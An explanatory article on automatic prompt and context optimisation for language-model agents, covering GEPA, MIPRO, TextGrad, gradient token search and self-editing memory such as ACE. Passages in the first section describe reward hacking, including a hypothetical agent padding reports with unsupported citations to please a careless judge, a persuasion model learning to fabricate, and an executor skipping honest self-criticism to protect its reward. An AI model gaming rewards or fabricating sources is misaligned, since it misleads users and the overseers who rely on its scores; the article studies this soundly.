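# Prompt and context optimisation as a way to understand and steer language model agents

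## What are prompt and context optimisation, and what can they tell us about an agent?

Prompt optimisation is the automatic search for instructions that make a language model score higher on some measure. Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, produce text by continuing the text they are given, so changing the wording can change the answer considerably without changing the model. For some years people looked for good wordings by hand, but a program can instead propose wordings, run the model with each one on a batch of tasks, score the results and keep the wordings that do well. Context optimisation extends the search to everything else the model reads, such as worked examples, stored notes and the output of tools.

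Most people who run such searches want a higher score. But a wording that brings out an ability or a bad habit is also evidence about the model, and sometimes about the task or the scoring rule. How strong that evidence is depends on the conclusion one wants to draw.

### What an agent reads

An agent is a language model that works through a task in several steps, usually with tools, under the direction of a surrounding program. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents more briefly as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". The surrounding program, called the scaffold or harness, assembles the text for the model, calls the model and runs the tools. The model's context is all the text it reads before it produces its next output.

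A hypothetical research agent answers questions by searching the web and writing a short report with citations, but it keeps citing pages that do not support its claims. At the first step, the scaffold gives the model a system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of the context), descriptions of a search tool and a tool for opening pages, perhaps an example of a good report, and the user's question. The model outputs a search request. The scaffold runs the search, adds the results to the context and calls the model again. By the tenth step, the context holds nine earlier outputs, the text of several web pages, and any notes the agent saved to a file and read back. A rollout is one complete run on one task, together with its score.

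The context cannot grow forever. Anthropic describes "context rot", in which models recall information less accurately as the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the context rises. A common remedy is compaction, where the scaffold has the model summarise the history and then starts afresh from the summary. By the time the research agent starts writing, a page from step three might be reduced to half a line in a summary. If that causes the bad citations, a better system prompt may not fix them, and the instruction that governs the summary should be optimised instead.

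### Context, weights and activations

Engineers can change what an agent does by altering its context or its weights, the numbers inside the model that training sets. They alter the weights by fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the desired behaviour, or by reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. *A Comprehensive Survey of Self-Evolving AI Agents* (Fang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) separates work on the model itself from work on the prompts, memory and tools around it. Activation steering is a third approach. It adds a vector to the model's activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes while it processes a particular text, and leaves both the text and the weights unchanged.

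For the research agent, a change of context could be a new line in the system prompt telling it to reopen each page before citing it. A change of weights could be fine-tuning on a few thousand well-sourced reports. Steering could add a vector computed from the difference between the model's activations on well-sourced and badly sourced reports. All three might reduce the bad citations, but fine-tuning and steering require access to the model's internals, or a provider who offers them as a service. Reinforcement learning, which also changes the weights, usually takes tens of thousands of rollouts for a new task, according to Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) in *GEPA*. A change of context requires only the ability to send text. Anyone can read the added text, and deleting it undoes the change. But Khattab, Singhvi and colleagues (2023) warn in *DSPy* that a prompt may not generalise to other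 models, other kinds of data or even other inputs.

Soft prompts are an intermediate case. A soft prompt is a sequence of optimised numerical vectors that engineers feed to the model in place of words. Like an ordinary prompt, it goes in the model's input and leaves the weights unchanged, but people can't read it as a sentence. Finding one also requires gradients, the derivatives that show how the output would shift with each small change in the input. Search over ordinary words can work without them. *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues, 2022) notes that companies that sell access to a model over the internet may not provide gradients.

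### The objective

Agrawal and colleagues state the optimisation problem for prompts and weights together. With the weights fixed, it reduces to choosing the prompts that give the highest expected reward:

$$P^{*} = \arg\max_{P}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,m)\sim \mathcal{T}}\left[\,\mu\big(\Phi(x;\,P,\theta),\; m\big)\right]$$

The symbols have the following meanings.

- $P$ is the collection of prompts in the system, one for each component that calls a model. A simple agent has a single one, its system prompt. Examples placed in the prompt count as part of it.
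- $\theta$ stands for the model weights, which do not change.
- $\Phi$ is the whole system, scaffold and tools included, and $x$ is one task. $\Phi(x; P, \theta)$ is therefore the output of the system on that task when it runs with those prompts and those weights.
- $m$ is whatever the scorer needs in order to judge the output, such as the correct answer, a marking scheme or a set of software tests.
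- $\mu$ is the scoring rule. It turns the output and $m$ into a number between 0 and 1, the reward. A fixed rule, a test or a judge model (a second language model that grades the output) may compute it.
- $\mathcal{T}$ is the distribution of tasks, i.e. the tasks the agent may meet and how often it meets each. The notation $(x,m)\sim\mathcal{T}$ means that a task and its scoring information come from that distribution.
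- $\mathbb{E}$ is the expected value, here the average reward over tasks from $\mathcal{T}$. Since language models usually pick their words partly at random, the average should also run over repeated attempts at the same task.
- $\arg\max_P$ selects the prompts for which that average is highest, and $P^{*}$ is the name of the winner.

Zhou and colleagues used a similar formula three years earlier, with a single instruction in place of $P$ and a single model call in place of $\Phi$.

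Nobody has all the tasks needed to compute this average, so the optimiser, the procedure that proposes and selects new prompts, works from a finite sample, usually with a cap on the number of rollouts. The executor is the model whose prompt is being improved. A second model, the reflector, often writes the proposed prompts. The validation set is the set of tasks whose scores decide which candidate prompt is kept. That prompt's validation score probably overstates how well it would do on other tasks, because it was selected partly for suiting the validation tasks in particular (overfitting). A fair estimate therefore needs a held-out test set of tasks that played no part in writing or selecting the prompt.

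A more basic gap is between $\mu$ and what the designer wanted. Suppose the research agent's judge model reads the report but never opens the cited pages, and grades how well sourced the report looks. A prompt that tells the agent to attach a citation to every sentence could then raise the reward while making the sourcing worse. Raising the reward in a way the designer did not intend is called reward hacking. The optimiser is still working correctly, because the formula contains $\mu$ and nothing about honest citation.

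### Where the methods came from

The early work aimed at analysis more than performance. In 2020 Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, in *AutoPrompt*, used gradients to search word by word for strings that would reveal what language models had learned in training. The strings worked but were mostly gibberish. The best one for judging whether a film review was favourable was "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally". Two years later the Automatic Prompt Engineer of Zhou and colleagues had a language model propose instructions in ordinary English and selected among them by score. It matched or beat human-written instructions on all 24 tasks of one benchmark. In 2023 Yang, Wang and colleagues introduced OPRO in *Large Language Models as Optimizers*. OPRO showed the proposing model its earlier attempts with their scores and asked for something better. In the same year Khattab and colleagues' DSPy moved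 from single prompts to whole pipelines, including agent loops. The engineer declares what each component should do, and a compiler builds the prompts, chiefly by collecting examples from runs that scored well. These optimisers still mostly lacked an account of how a run had gone wrong. Cheng, Nie and Swaminathan (2024), in *Trace is the Next AutoDiff*, argued that a score alone gives no direction for improvement, and gave their optimiser the execution trace, the record of intermediate steps and results, along with the feedback. Reading whole agent traces became prominent in 2025 with GEPA, in which the reflector studies the executor's reasoning, tool calls and error messages before it rewrites a prompt.

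### Three conclusions a search may support

A successful search returns a prompt and a set of scores. People draw three different conclusions from these results: that some context produces a behaviour, that the output depends on a particular part of the context, or that the reward favours a particular strategy. Because the same prompt can suggest all three, it is easy to gather evidence for one conclusion and report a different one.

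That some context produces behaviour X is the easiest to establish. It takes one context, and enough fresh rollouts to show that X appears reliably with it and less often without it. Yang and colleagues report a clear case on a set of school mathematics problems. Their executor, a version of Google's PaLM 2 without instruction tuning, solved 34.0% of the problems with no added instruction and 80.2% with "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step." The weights were the same throughout, so the 34.0% had badly understated what the model could do. (They list the instructions with the highest test scores, so the top figure may be a little generous. It hardly matters against a gap of 46 points.)

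Failing to find a prompt that elicits an ability does not show that a model lacks it. In *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019) pointed out that any given prompt yields only a lower bound on a model's knowledge, since a better prompt may exist. On a test of factual recall, hand-written prompts drew the right answer 31.1% of the time. A combination of automatically discovered prompts raised this to 39.6%, and Shin and colleagues later reached 43.3% with AutoPrompt. Each improvement showed that the previous score was too low, but none of the scores sets an upper limit on what the model knows. For the same reason, when AutoPrompt did little better than chance at recognising paraphrases, Shin and colleagues declined to conclude that the model lacked the ability.

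A successful search can also mislead, because the optimiser may write the answer into the prompt. To prevent this, Shin and colleagues barred their optimiser from using proper nouns or any word that was a correct answer in the training data. They also found that when the data was imbalanced, the prompts often just made the most common label more likely. Even a sound demonstration doesn't show how often a behaviour occurs in ordinary use. If the research agent invented a source in nine runs out of ten under a particular system prompt, that would show that text alone can make it do so, but its everyday errors might have a different cause.

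To claim that an output depends on part of the context, one has to change that part and check whether the output changes. An ablation removes or replaces part of a system to measure what that part contributes. Shin and colleagues ran an early test of this kind on models that were supposed to extract a fact from a sentence, such as where an actor was born. They replaced the true answer in each sentence with a random false one, such as Yokohama with Yorkshire, and counted a reply as correct only if it followed the altered sentence. The accuracy of BERT, a language model from Google, fell from 90.7% to 56.4%, while that of a conventional extraction system barely changed (58.0% and 58.8%). Much of BERT's apparent reading had therefore been recall from training. The researchers also ran a new prompt search on the altered data, so the test is not a pure ablation. But the new search should have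 helped BERT adapt, which makes the fall stronger evidence of recall.

The same test would work for the research agent. We could replace the text of a cited page with text that contradicts the claim, keep the rest of the context the same, and rerun the agent from that step several times. If the agent still makes the claim, it was not taking it from the page. A deletion that changes nothing needs more careful interpretation, because a snippet in the search results may have contained the same fact, and either copy would have been enough.

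Without evidence of this sort, an optimised prompt is a poor guide to causes, however sensible it sounds. An explanation is faithful if it names what produces the output, rather than only sounding right. There is little reason to think that "Take a deep breath" helped by stopping the model from rushing, because "Break this down." scored almost as high in the same experiment, at 79.9%. Similar meanings didn't guarantee similar scores either: "Let's think step by step." scored 71.8%, and a longer sentence with much the same meaning scored only 58.8%.

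The conclusion that a reward favours a particular strategy is more about the scoring rule than the model, and it needs the most evidence. The strategy should be rare or absent before the search and common after it, and removing it from the prompt should lower the reward. Ideally, the strategy also becomes less common when the designer fixes the reward and reruns the search. Several independent searches that find the same strategy are much stronger evidence than a single search, which could have found it by chance.

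Training a model's weights can produce similar findings. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning which rewarded only successful persuasion substantially increased misaligned behaviour, including fabrication. The paper's explanation is that the reward favoured whatever strategies shifted beliefs most, whether honest or not. The advantage of prompt search is that the optimiser has to put the strategy into words, so a person can find it by reading the prompt.

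An optimised prompt may not state a strategy that the model was already following. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible*, found this in a word game where the executor had to criticise its own answers and a frank criticism could reduce its reward. In an early version, the executor often skipped the criticism even before optimisation, so the optimised prompt did not need to tell it to. They changed the task to demand criticism more forcefully, and they suggest that anyone who wants to measure what a reward encourages may have to begin with a model that does not already hack it. The research agent, as described, does not meet that condition because it cited badly from the start. A search under the careless judge could therefore return a system prompt that never mentions citations, even though the judge rewards bad ones.

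## How does an optimiser search for a better prompt?

An optimiser can't try every possible prompt, so it needs a way to write promising candidates and choose which ones to test with more rollouts. This section describes GEPA (Genetic-Pareto) in detail because it handles agents with several prompts and learns from full records of their runs. Agrawal and colleagues presented it at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2026. Other optimisers differ from it mainly in what they learn from a failed run and which candidates they build on.

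### One round of GEPA

Suppose the research agent has two modules (components that call a model), each with its own prompt. One module writes search queries and the other writes the report. The designer supplies a set of tasks and a feedback function, a scoring rule that returns text as well as a number.

GEPA first splits the tasks into a feedback set, from which the reflector learns, and a validation set. It scores the original prompts on every validation task and stores the scores task by task. At this point the pool of candidates has one entry. GEPA then repeats these steps until it has used up its rollouts:

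1. Choose a parent from the pool.
2. Choose one module to change. GEPA takes the modules in turn.
3. Draw a minibatch (a small sample) from the feedback set and run the parent on it. Record what the module read and wrote, the scores, and the text from the feedback function.
4. Show the reflector the module's current prompt and these records, and have it write a new prompt.
5. Copy the parent, insert the new prompt, and run this child on the same minibatch.
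6. If the child's average score is higher than the parent's, add it to the pool and score it on the whole validation set. Otherwise discard it.

Agrawal and colleagues used minibatches of three tasks in all their GEPA experiments. According to *AdaGEPA* (2026), which modifies the method, GEPA's default sampler goes through the feedback set in shuffled order, so a task normally comes up again only after the others have been used. At the end of the search, GEPA returns the candidate with the highest average score on the validation set.

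Many scoring rules produce useful text while computing a score, such as a compiler's error message, and then discard it. GEPA keeps this text in step 3 and passes it to the reflector. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, the feedback function lists the relevant articles that the system has not yet retrieved. On IFBench, which tests whether a model follows exact constraints on its output, it lists which constraints the answer met and which it broke. For the research agent, the feedback function might report that the page cited for the third claim never mentions the subject.

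The reflector's instructions tell it to work out what the task is, to "identify all niche and domain specific factual information" in the records, and to write down any strategy that seems to generalise. The resulting prompts can be long. For the second search on HotpotQA, the starting prompt only told the module to produce a query from a question and a summary. The optimised prompt told it to look for the missing documents and avoid rephrasing the question. It added that if the summary gives the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, the query should target the region, for example "Madeira archipelago population in 2011". The Madeira query looks like a leftover from one training question. GEPA has no step that removes such leftovers, so they stay unless a later rewrite drops them.

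Three tasks make a coarse test. Suppose the tasks are pass or fail, the parent passes each with probability one half, and the new prompt makes no difference. The child will still beat the parent in about 34% of rounds by luck. The minibatch is therefore only a first filter, and the serious comparison happens on the validation set, which also uses most of the rollouts. A discarded child uses six rollouts (three for the parent and three for the child), whereas on HotpotQA an accepted one uses 300 more, since the validation set has 300 tasks. The HotpotQA search with Qwen3 8B, a small open model from Alibaba, had a total budget of 6,871 rollouts, enough for at most 22 full evaluations. The whole search therefore compared only about twenty prompts thoroughly, so the prompt it found may not be optimal.

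Another optimiser, SkillOpt, applies a stricter test before accepting a change. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), which compares it with GEPA, explains that SkillOpt keeps a single current text and makes a limited number of edits to it at each step. It accepts an edit only if the score on a separate selection set beats the best so far, and it keeps a record of rejected edits so that the reflector is less likely to propose them again. As a result, SkillOpt accepts fewer edits that scored well by chance, but it has to run the larger test every time and has only one text to build on.

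### Choosing the parent

The obvious rule for step 1 is greedy: always extend the candidate with the best average. Agrawal and colleagues show a run in which this rule found one improvement straight away, then spent the rest of the budget on failed attempts to refine it. GEPA instead looks at which candidate is best on each task. Suppose the pool holds three candidates with these scores on three validation tasks:

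| Candidate | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| P1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| P2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.40 |

A greedy search always extends P1. GEPA notes that P1 has the top score on tasks 1 and 3 and that P2 has the top score on task 2. It then draws a parent at random, with a probability proportional to the number of tasks on which the candidate has the top score:

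$$\Pr(P_k) = \frac{f_k}{\sum_i f_i}$$

Here $f_k$ is that number for candidate $P_k$, so $f_0 = 0$, $f_1 = 2$ and $f_2 = 1$. GEPA draws P1 with probability 2/3 and P2 with probability 1/3, and never draws P0. If the pool stayed the same for five rounds, GEPA would extend P2 at least once with probability $1-(2/3)^5$, or about 87%.

The "Pareto" in the name refers to the Pareto front, the set of candidates that no other candidate dominates. One candidate dominates another if it scores at least as well on every task and better on at least one. GEPA chooses parents only from candidates on this front that also have the top score, alone or tied, on at least one task. P0 is on the front because it beats P1 on task 2 and beats P2 on tasks 1 and 3, but GEPA excludes it as a parent because it does not have the top score on any task. GEPA also excludes dominated candidates that tie for a top score.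 If the pool gained a P3 with scores (0.3, 0.7, 0.1), it would tie with P2 on task 2, but P2 dominates it, so the selection probabilities would not change. *AdaGEPA* makes clear that excluded candidates stay in the pool and only lose their chance of becoming parents.

P2 is worth extending because it probably contains something useful for task 2 that P1 lacks. A later rewrite might keep this and improve the weak scores on the other two tasks. *Beneath the Surface* (2026), which applies GEPA and other optimisers to the scaffolds of agents, describes the rule as a way to preserve access to "task specialists". These specialists are useful only as starting points for later rewrites. If the search stopped now, GEPA would return P1, because it chooses the final prompt by average score.

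With pass-or-fail scores, the draw is much more even than in the example, so GEPA explores a good deal more than the word "best" suggests. Suppose one candidate passes 180 of 300 tasks and another passes 150, including some that the first one fails. Each has the best score on every task it passes, and they tie for the best score on the tasks that neither passes. The weaker candidate therefore becomes the parent at least 45% of the time.

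Agrawal and colleagues tested the rule by replacing it and keeping the rest of GEPA the same. One replacement was the greedy rule. The other was beam search, which keeps the few candidates with the highest averages (four in this case) and extends those. All the runs used Qwen3 8B:

| Rule | HotpotQA | IFBench | HoVer | PUPA | Average | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting prompts | 42.33 | 36.90 | 35.33 | 80.82 | 48.84 | |
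| Greedy | 58.33 | 30.44 | 45.33 | 85.45 | 54.89 | +6.05 |
| Beam search | 57.33 | 36.39 | 41.00 | 81.08 | 53.95 | +5.11 |
| GEPA's rule | 62.33 | 38.61 | 52.33 | 91.85 | 61.28 | +12.44 |

(HoVer tests whether a system can find the documents needed to check a claim, and PUPA tests whether it can use an outside model without leaking private details.)

GEPA's rule gained twice as much as the greedy rule and came first on all four benchmarks. On IFBench, the greedy search lowered the score. The test there uses kinds of constraint that do not occur in the training tasks, so the greedy search may have refined a prompt that suited only the training constraints. The table gives one score for each rule and benchmark, all from a single small model, and does not show how much the scores would vary between runs. I am therefore more confident that GEPA's rule is better than that it doubles the gain.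 Still, the experiment shows that the same reflector, tasks and budget can produce quite different prompts depending on the rule for choosing parents, so a strategy missing from the final prompt may have been on a branch that the search abandoned.

### Merging two candidates

Each rewrite changes one module, so two branches of the search may improve different modules. One descendant of the original research agent might have a better query prompt, and another a better report prompt. GEPA's optional merging step puts both prompts into one agent without using a model to write anything.

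The step takes two candidates that share an ancestor but don't descend from each other. The ancestor must not outscore either candidate, and there must be at least one module that only one of them has changed. GEPA then copies the ancestor. For each module, the copy gets the changed prompt if only one candidate has changed it, or the higher-scoring candidate's version if both have. The result must pass the minibatch test like any other child.

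Agrawal and colleagues allowed at most five merges per search. Merging raised the average gain over six benchmarks from 12.19 to 13.33 points with GPT-4.1 Mini, a commercial model from OpenAI, but lowered it from 9.62 to 7.17 with Qwen3 8B. They attribute the drop to the timing of the merges, since they used the same settings for both models and merging should help most once the branches have had time to diverge. They did not test this explanation. Scores on the two mathematics benchmarks were identical with and without merging, as expected, because those systems have only one module.

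### MIPROv2: choosing instructions and examples together

GEPA writes its candidate prompts one after another, each based on an earlier one. *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues, 2024) introduces MIPRO, which instead writes all its candidate instructions and demonstrations first and then searches for the best combination. DSPy includes a later version, MIPROv2.

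The optimiser begins, like DSPy's earlier ones, by collecting worked examples from runs that scored well. Each run gives every module an example of its own inputs and outputs. Nobody has to label the intermediate steps, because the optimiser treats every step in a high-scoring run as a good one, although this sometimes turns a bad step into an example. A second model then proposes several instructions for each module, using a summary of the data, a summary of the program and some of the worked examples. Finally, the optimiser searches over combinations of one instruction and one set of examples for each module.

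Agrawal and colleagues ran MIPROv2 with 18 instructions and 18 sets of examples. If each of the research agent's two modules had that many to choose from, there would be $(18 \times 18)^2 = 104{,}976$ combinations. MIPRO tries a small fraction of them, each on a minibatch. It uses a statistical model called a Tree-structured Parzen Estimator to estimate which choices tend to go with high scores and to pick the next combination to try. Every so often, the optimiser runs the combination with the best average so far on the full training set, and at the end it returns the best of those it has fully tested.

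MIPRO uses a statistical model because the score comes only at the end of a run, which makes it hard to tell how much each module contributed. Testing one change at a time can miss pairs of changes that work well together. For example, better search queries may not help the research agent until the report module also makes proper use of the pages they find. MIPRO models the choices jointly, so it can detect such a pair if it happens to try it. But as Opsahl-Ong and colleagues acknowledge, it cannot use what it learns from the scores to improve the proposals themselves. If none of the 18 instructions tells the agent to open a page before citing it, the search will never produce one that does. GEPA can write such an instruction if its reflector identifies the problem in the records.

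The experiments with MIPRO also show that instructions help more on some tasks and examples help more on others. In one task, Llama 3 8B (an open model from Meta) had to predict heart disease from 13 facts about a patient. It scored 26.8% on the test set with the starting prompt, 25.8% after a search over instructions alone, and 79.2% after a search over examples alone. The starting prompt contained no diagnostic criteria, and the instruction search didn't find any. Instructions helped more than examples in a version of HotpotQA where the required answer format depended on whether the answer was a person, a date or a place. A few sentences can state many conditional rules that a handful of examples can't cover. Searching over instructions alone raised the score from 6% to 14.6%, searching over examples alone raised it to 10.4%, and searching over both together raised it to 23.3%.

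In most of the tasks, examples alone did better than instructions alone. GEPA, which optimises only instructions, later beat MIPROv2, which optimises instructions and examples together, and GEPA's prompts were up to 9.2 times shorter. Agrawal and colleagues attribute GEPA's better results partly to newer models, which follow instructions and analyse their own outputs better than 2024 models did.

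### TextGrad: passing criticism back through the system

MIPRO uses only scores to learn which module deserves credit. TextGrad (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) instead prompts a model to work this out in writing. The method is based on backpropagation, the standard procedure for training neural networks. Backpropagation measures the error at the output, then works backwards through the network to calculate how each earlier number contributed to it. TextGrad also works backwards, but through a system of model calls, and it passes back criticism in ordinary English.

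For a system in which a prompt leads to a prediction and an evaluator comments on the prediction, Yuksekgonul and colleagues write:

$$\frac{\partial\,\text{Evaluation}}{\partial\,\text{Prompt}} = \nabla_{\text{LLM}}\!\left(\text{Prompt},\ \text{Prediction},\ \frac{\partial\,\text{Evaluation}}{\partial\,\text{Prediction}}\right)$$

The fractions here are pieces of text, not derivatives. The one on the right explains how the prediction should change. $\nabla_{\text{LLM}}$ is a call to a language model, which reads the prompt, the prediction and that explanation. The model then writes the fraction on the left, which explains how the prompt should change. Another call rewrites the prompt accordingly.

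In the research agent, the feedback passes back through more steps. The evaluator might flag an unsupported claim. The next call might trace the problem to a search result that was too general, and the call after that might suggest adding a request for primary sources to the query prompt. If several later steps use the same output, TextGrad collects the criticism from all of them. Each step back adds at most one model call.

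In TextGrad's prompt experiments, GPT-4o criticised the answers of the weaker GPT-3.5. The optimiser ran for 12 rounds with three training questions in each, and kept a new prompt only if it improved the validation score. On an object-counting task, accuracy rose from 77.8% to 91.9%, and the new prompt told the model to list every item with its quantity before adding up the quantities. The procedure keeps only one current prompt, so the search has no earlier branches to go back to.

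The comparison with gradients is older than TextGrad. Pryzant, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search*, had a model criticise a prompt and then edit it in the "opposite semantic direction" of the criticism, with a beam search to choose among the edits. Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, found that the comparison doesn't describe what happens very well. If criticism worked like a gradient, training on wrong answers should push the prompt in the wrong direction. They replaced the correct training answers with wrong ones in three sets of questions, on science, logic and arithmetic, and optimised prompts for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Test accuracy did not fall significantly on any of them. They also replaced the chain of criticism with a single request to rewrite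 the prompt. The chain did significantly better only on the logic puzzles, and only when there was no validation check.

Melcer and colleagues think the searches mostly found general advice, such as to reason step by step, to avoid concluding "unknown", or to be brief enough to stay within the length limit. Wrong answers do little harm to such advice. The evidence is stronger for the searches without a validation check, which they ran 30 times in each configuration. They ran the searches with a check only five times, so they could easily have missed a real effect. They also tested single model calls, whereas the chain of criticism should be most useful in systems with several steps. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat a reflector's diagnosis as a finding, because a prompt can improve even when the criticism behind it is wrong.

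### Searching with real gradients

Anyone who has the model's weights can use actual derivatives. A language model turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers, before it does anything else. The loss is a number that is low when the model gives the desired output. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at one position in the prompt. If $e_v$ is the embedding of the current token $v$ and $e_w$ that of a possible replacement $w$, then the change in the loss is roughly

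$$L(w) - L(v) \approx (e_w - e_v)^{\top} g$$

This first-order estimate assumes that the loss changes linearly between the current token's embedding and the new one's. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, with $g = (2, -1)$ and $e_v = (0.5, 0.5)$. A replacement at $(0.1, 0.6)$ moves the embedding by $(-0.4, 0.1)$, so the estimated change in loss is $-0.8 - 0.1 = -0.9$, an improvement. A replacement at $(0.9, 0.2)$ gives $0.8 + 0.3 = +1.1$, which is worse.

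The estimate takes very little compute. One forward and backward pass through the model gives $g$, and multiplying $g$ by the embedding table ranks every token in the vocabulary. The alternative, as *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) points out, is to run the model once for every possible swap, which can mean tens of thousands of runs for one position. The method comes from *HotFlip* (2017), which used it to find tiny changes to a text, sometimes a single character, that make a classifier give the wrong answer.

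The estimate may be inaccurate because swapping one token for another is a jump, and the loss may curve a great deal along the way. In AutoPrompt, Shin and colleagues therefore used the estimate only to shortlist tokens. They took the 10 or 100 tokens with the best estimates, ran the model with each one, and kept the token that actually made the correct answers most likely. They repeated this over many rounds. Trying various settings of this search on film reviews took two days on eight graphics cards.

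Soft prompts avoid the jumps because their vectors need not correspond to any token. The vectors can move in small steps, for which the gradient is a much better guide. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, placed the vectors before the embedded input and adjusted them by ordinary gradient descent. For the largest version of Google's T5 model, with 11 billion weights, a soft prompt of five vectors has 20,480 adjustable numbers. On a benchmark of language understanding, soft prompts of 100 vectors did as well as fine-tuning all the weights of a model that size, but they did worse than fine-tuning with smaller models.

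### Why only some of the results are readable

The loss doesn't reward readable text. Token search will put any token in any position if that lowers the loss, whether or not it fits the tokens around it. Very few of the possible strings are sentences, so the best string is very unlikely to be one. This is why the prompt AutoPrompt found for film reviews was gibberish.

Soft prompts may have no words to recover. The usual way to read one is to replace each vector with the nearest word. Lester and colleagues often found the names of the answer categories this way, but they had used those names as the starting point, and otherwise they couldn't interpret the prompts. *Prompt Waywardness* (Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) then showed that a soft prompt can do one task well, such as judging film reviews, while its nearest words read as instructions for a different task. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues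 trained soft prompts for GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on five classification tasks, and added a term to the loss that pulled the vectors towards an unrelated text. On four of the five tasks, the nearest words matched at least 94% of the chosen text on average, and accuracy fell by 2% or less in relative terms.

GEPA, MIPRO and TextGrad produce readable prompts because a language model writes them. The model learned to write from human text and is prompted for instructions, so the candidates are in ordinary language before any scoring begins. The scoring does not reward readability, so the optimiser would keep an odd sentence if it improved the score.

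Restricting prompts to ordinary language also narrows the search. A reflector would rarely propose a string like AutoPrompt's, however well it worked, so a search over model-written prompts can miss behaviours that such a string would bring out.

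## How do agents rewrite their own notes, memory and scaffold?

The searches described so far are offline. They choose a prompt using a set of training tasks, and the prompt then stays fixed while the agent is in use. An agent can also optimise online, using evidence from each task to revise the text it will read next time. In the usual online test, the agent attempts each task with its current notes and updates them only afterwards.

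The research agent could keep a file of lessons. After a user complains about a bad citation, the agent might add "open each page before citing it", and the scaffold would put the file into the context of every later task. The file would be hard to keep useful over hundreds of updates, since each one may be based on a single run.

### How rewriting can destroy the notes

*Dynamic Cheatsheet* (2025) introduced an early method for agents to rewrite their own memory. The agent keeps a memory of strategies and code snippets, and in the cumulative mode a model rewrites the whole memory after each problem. The method does not need to be given the correct answers, because the model itself selects what to keep.

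*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this method on AppWorld, a benchmark where agents write code to operate simulated apps such as email and a file system. At step 60, the memory held 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut the memory to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent scored with no memory. The paper calls this context collapse.

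This single case does not show how often such collapses happen. It is also unclear why a nearly empty memory did worse than none. The short summary may have contained bad advice, or the long instructions for using the memory may have distracted the agent.

Rewriting can also lose notes gradually. If each rewrite had a 1% chance of dropping any given note, about 45% of the original notes would be gone after 60 rewrites, including some the agent still needs.

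### ACE: editing one entry at a time

Zhang and colleagues designed ACE (Agentic Context Engineering) to avoid both problems. ACE stores its notes as a playbook of separate entries, each with an identifier, a short piece of advice, and counts of how often the advice helped and how often it did harm. In the research agent's playbook, entry 14 might be "Open each page before citing it, because search snippets leave out qualifications", counted as helpful six times and harmful once.

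ACE divides the work between three roles. The generator, which is the agent itself, attempts a task with the playbook in its context and marks entries as useful or misleading. The reflector reads the record of the run, along with the correct answer or any error messages, and draws lessons. The curator turns the lessons into a few new or corrected entries. Ordinary code then merges these into the playbook without calling a language model. It appends new entries, updates existing ones in place, and removes near-duplicates.

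If the research agent later fails because a website was offline, the curator might add an entry about looking for archived copies. ACE would leave entry 14 unchanged, whereas a model that rewrote the whole file could shorten or drop it.

The itemised updates account for most of ACE's benefit. On AppWorld's normal test set, the agent averaged 53.3 points without a playbook and 70.3 with ACE. When Zhang and colleagues switched off the itemised updates, the average fell to 56.9. Removing the separate reflector and going through the training tasks only once did less damage, and left the average at 63.1. (Another table, apparently with the same settings, gives the full system 67.6 instead of 70.3, so a difference of two or three points may be noise.)

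The counters record which entries the generator marked as helpful, so they are less informative than they look. Only an ablation would show whether entry 14 makes any difference.

### Results on AppWorld and finance

Zhang and colleagues compared ACE with GEPA and Dynamic Cheatsheet, using the open model DeepSeek-V3.1. They used the same model for all three ACE roles, so a stronger reflector could not have passed its own knowledge to the agent. Besides AppWorld, the table covers two financial benchmarks. In FiNER, the model labels items in financial documents with one of 139 types, and in Formula, it applies financial concepts in calculations.

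| Method | Correct answers available while learning? | AppWorld | FiNER | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | | 42.4 | 70.7 | 67.5 |
| GEPA, offline | Yes | 46.4 | 73.5 | 71.5 |
| ACE, offline | Yes | 59.4 | 78.3 | 85.5 |
| ACE, offline | No | 57.2 | 71.1 | 83.0 |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet, online | No | 51.9 | 68.3 | 62.5 |
| ACE, online | No | 59.5 | 67.3 | 78.5 |

The AppWorld column averages four scores. They are the share of tasks the agent completed and the share of scenarios (groups of related tasks) in which it completed every task, each measured on a normal and a harder test set.

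Offline ACE beat GEPA by 13 points on AppWorld and 14 on Formula. Online ACE scored 59.5 on AppWorld, 7.6 points above Dynamic Cheatsheet, but only after a warm-up on the training tasks. Without the warm-up it scored 56.1, a lead of 4.2 points. Online scores on AppWorld may also overstate how well the agent's lessons generalise, since a lesson from one task can help with a closely related task in the same scenario.

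The gain also varies with the model. Offline ACE raised GPT-5.1's average on the normal test set by 6 points, from 54.2 to 60.2. DeepSeek-V3.1 started from almost the same score and gained 17 points.

ACE uses fewer input tokens than GEPA, largely because it doesn't test its updates. On AppWorld, ACE used 39 million during optimisation, while GEPA used 204 million, including 139 million for validation. (The rollout counts conflict, with one table listing 357 for ACE and 1,434 for GEPA, and another listing 2,075 and 1,455.) The drawback of skipping tests is that ACE can add a bad lesson to its playbook without checking how it affects the score.

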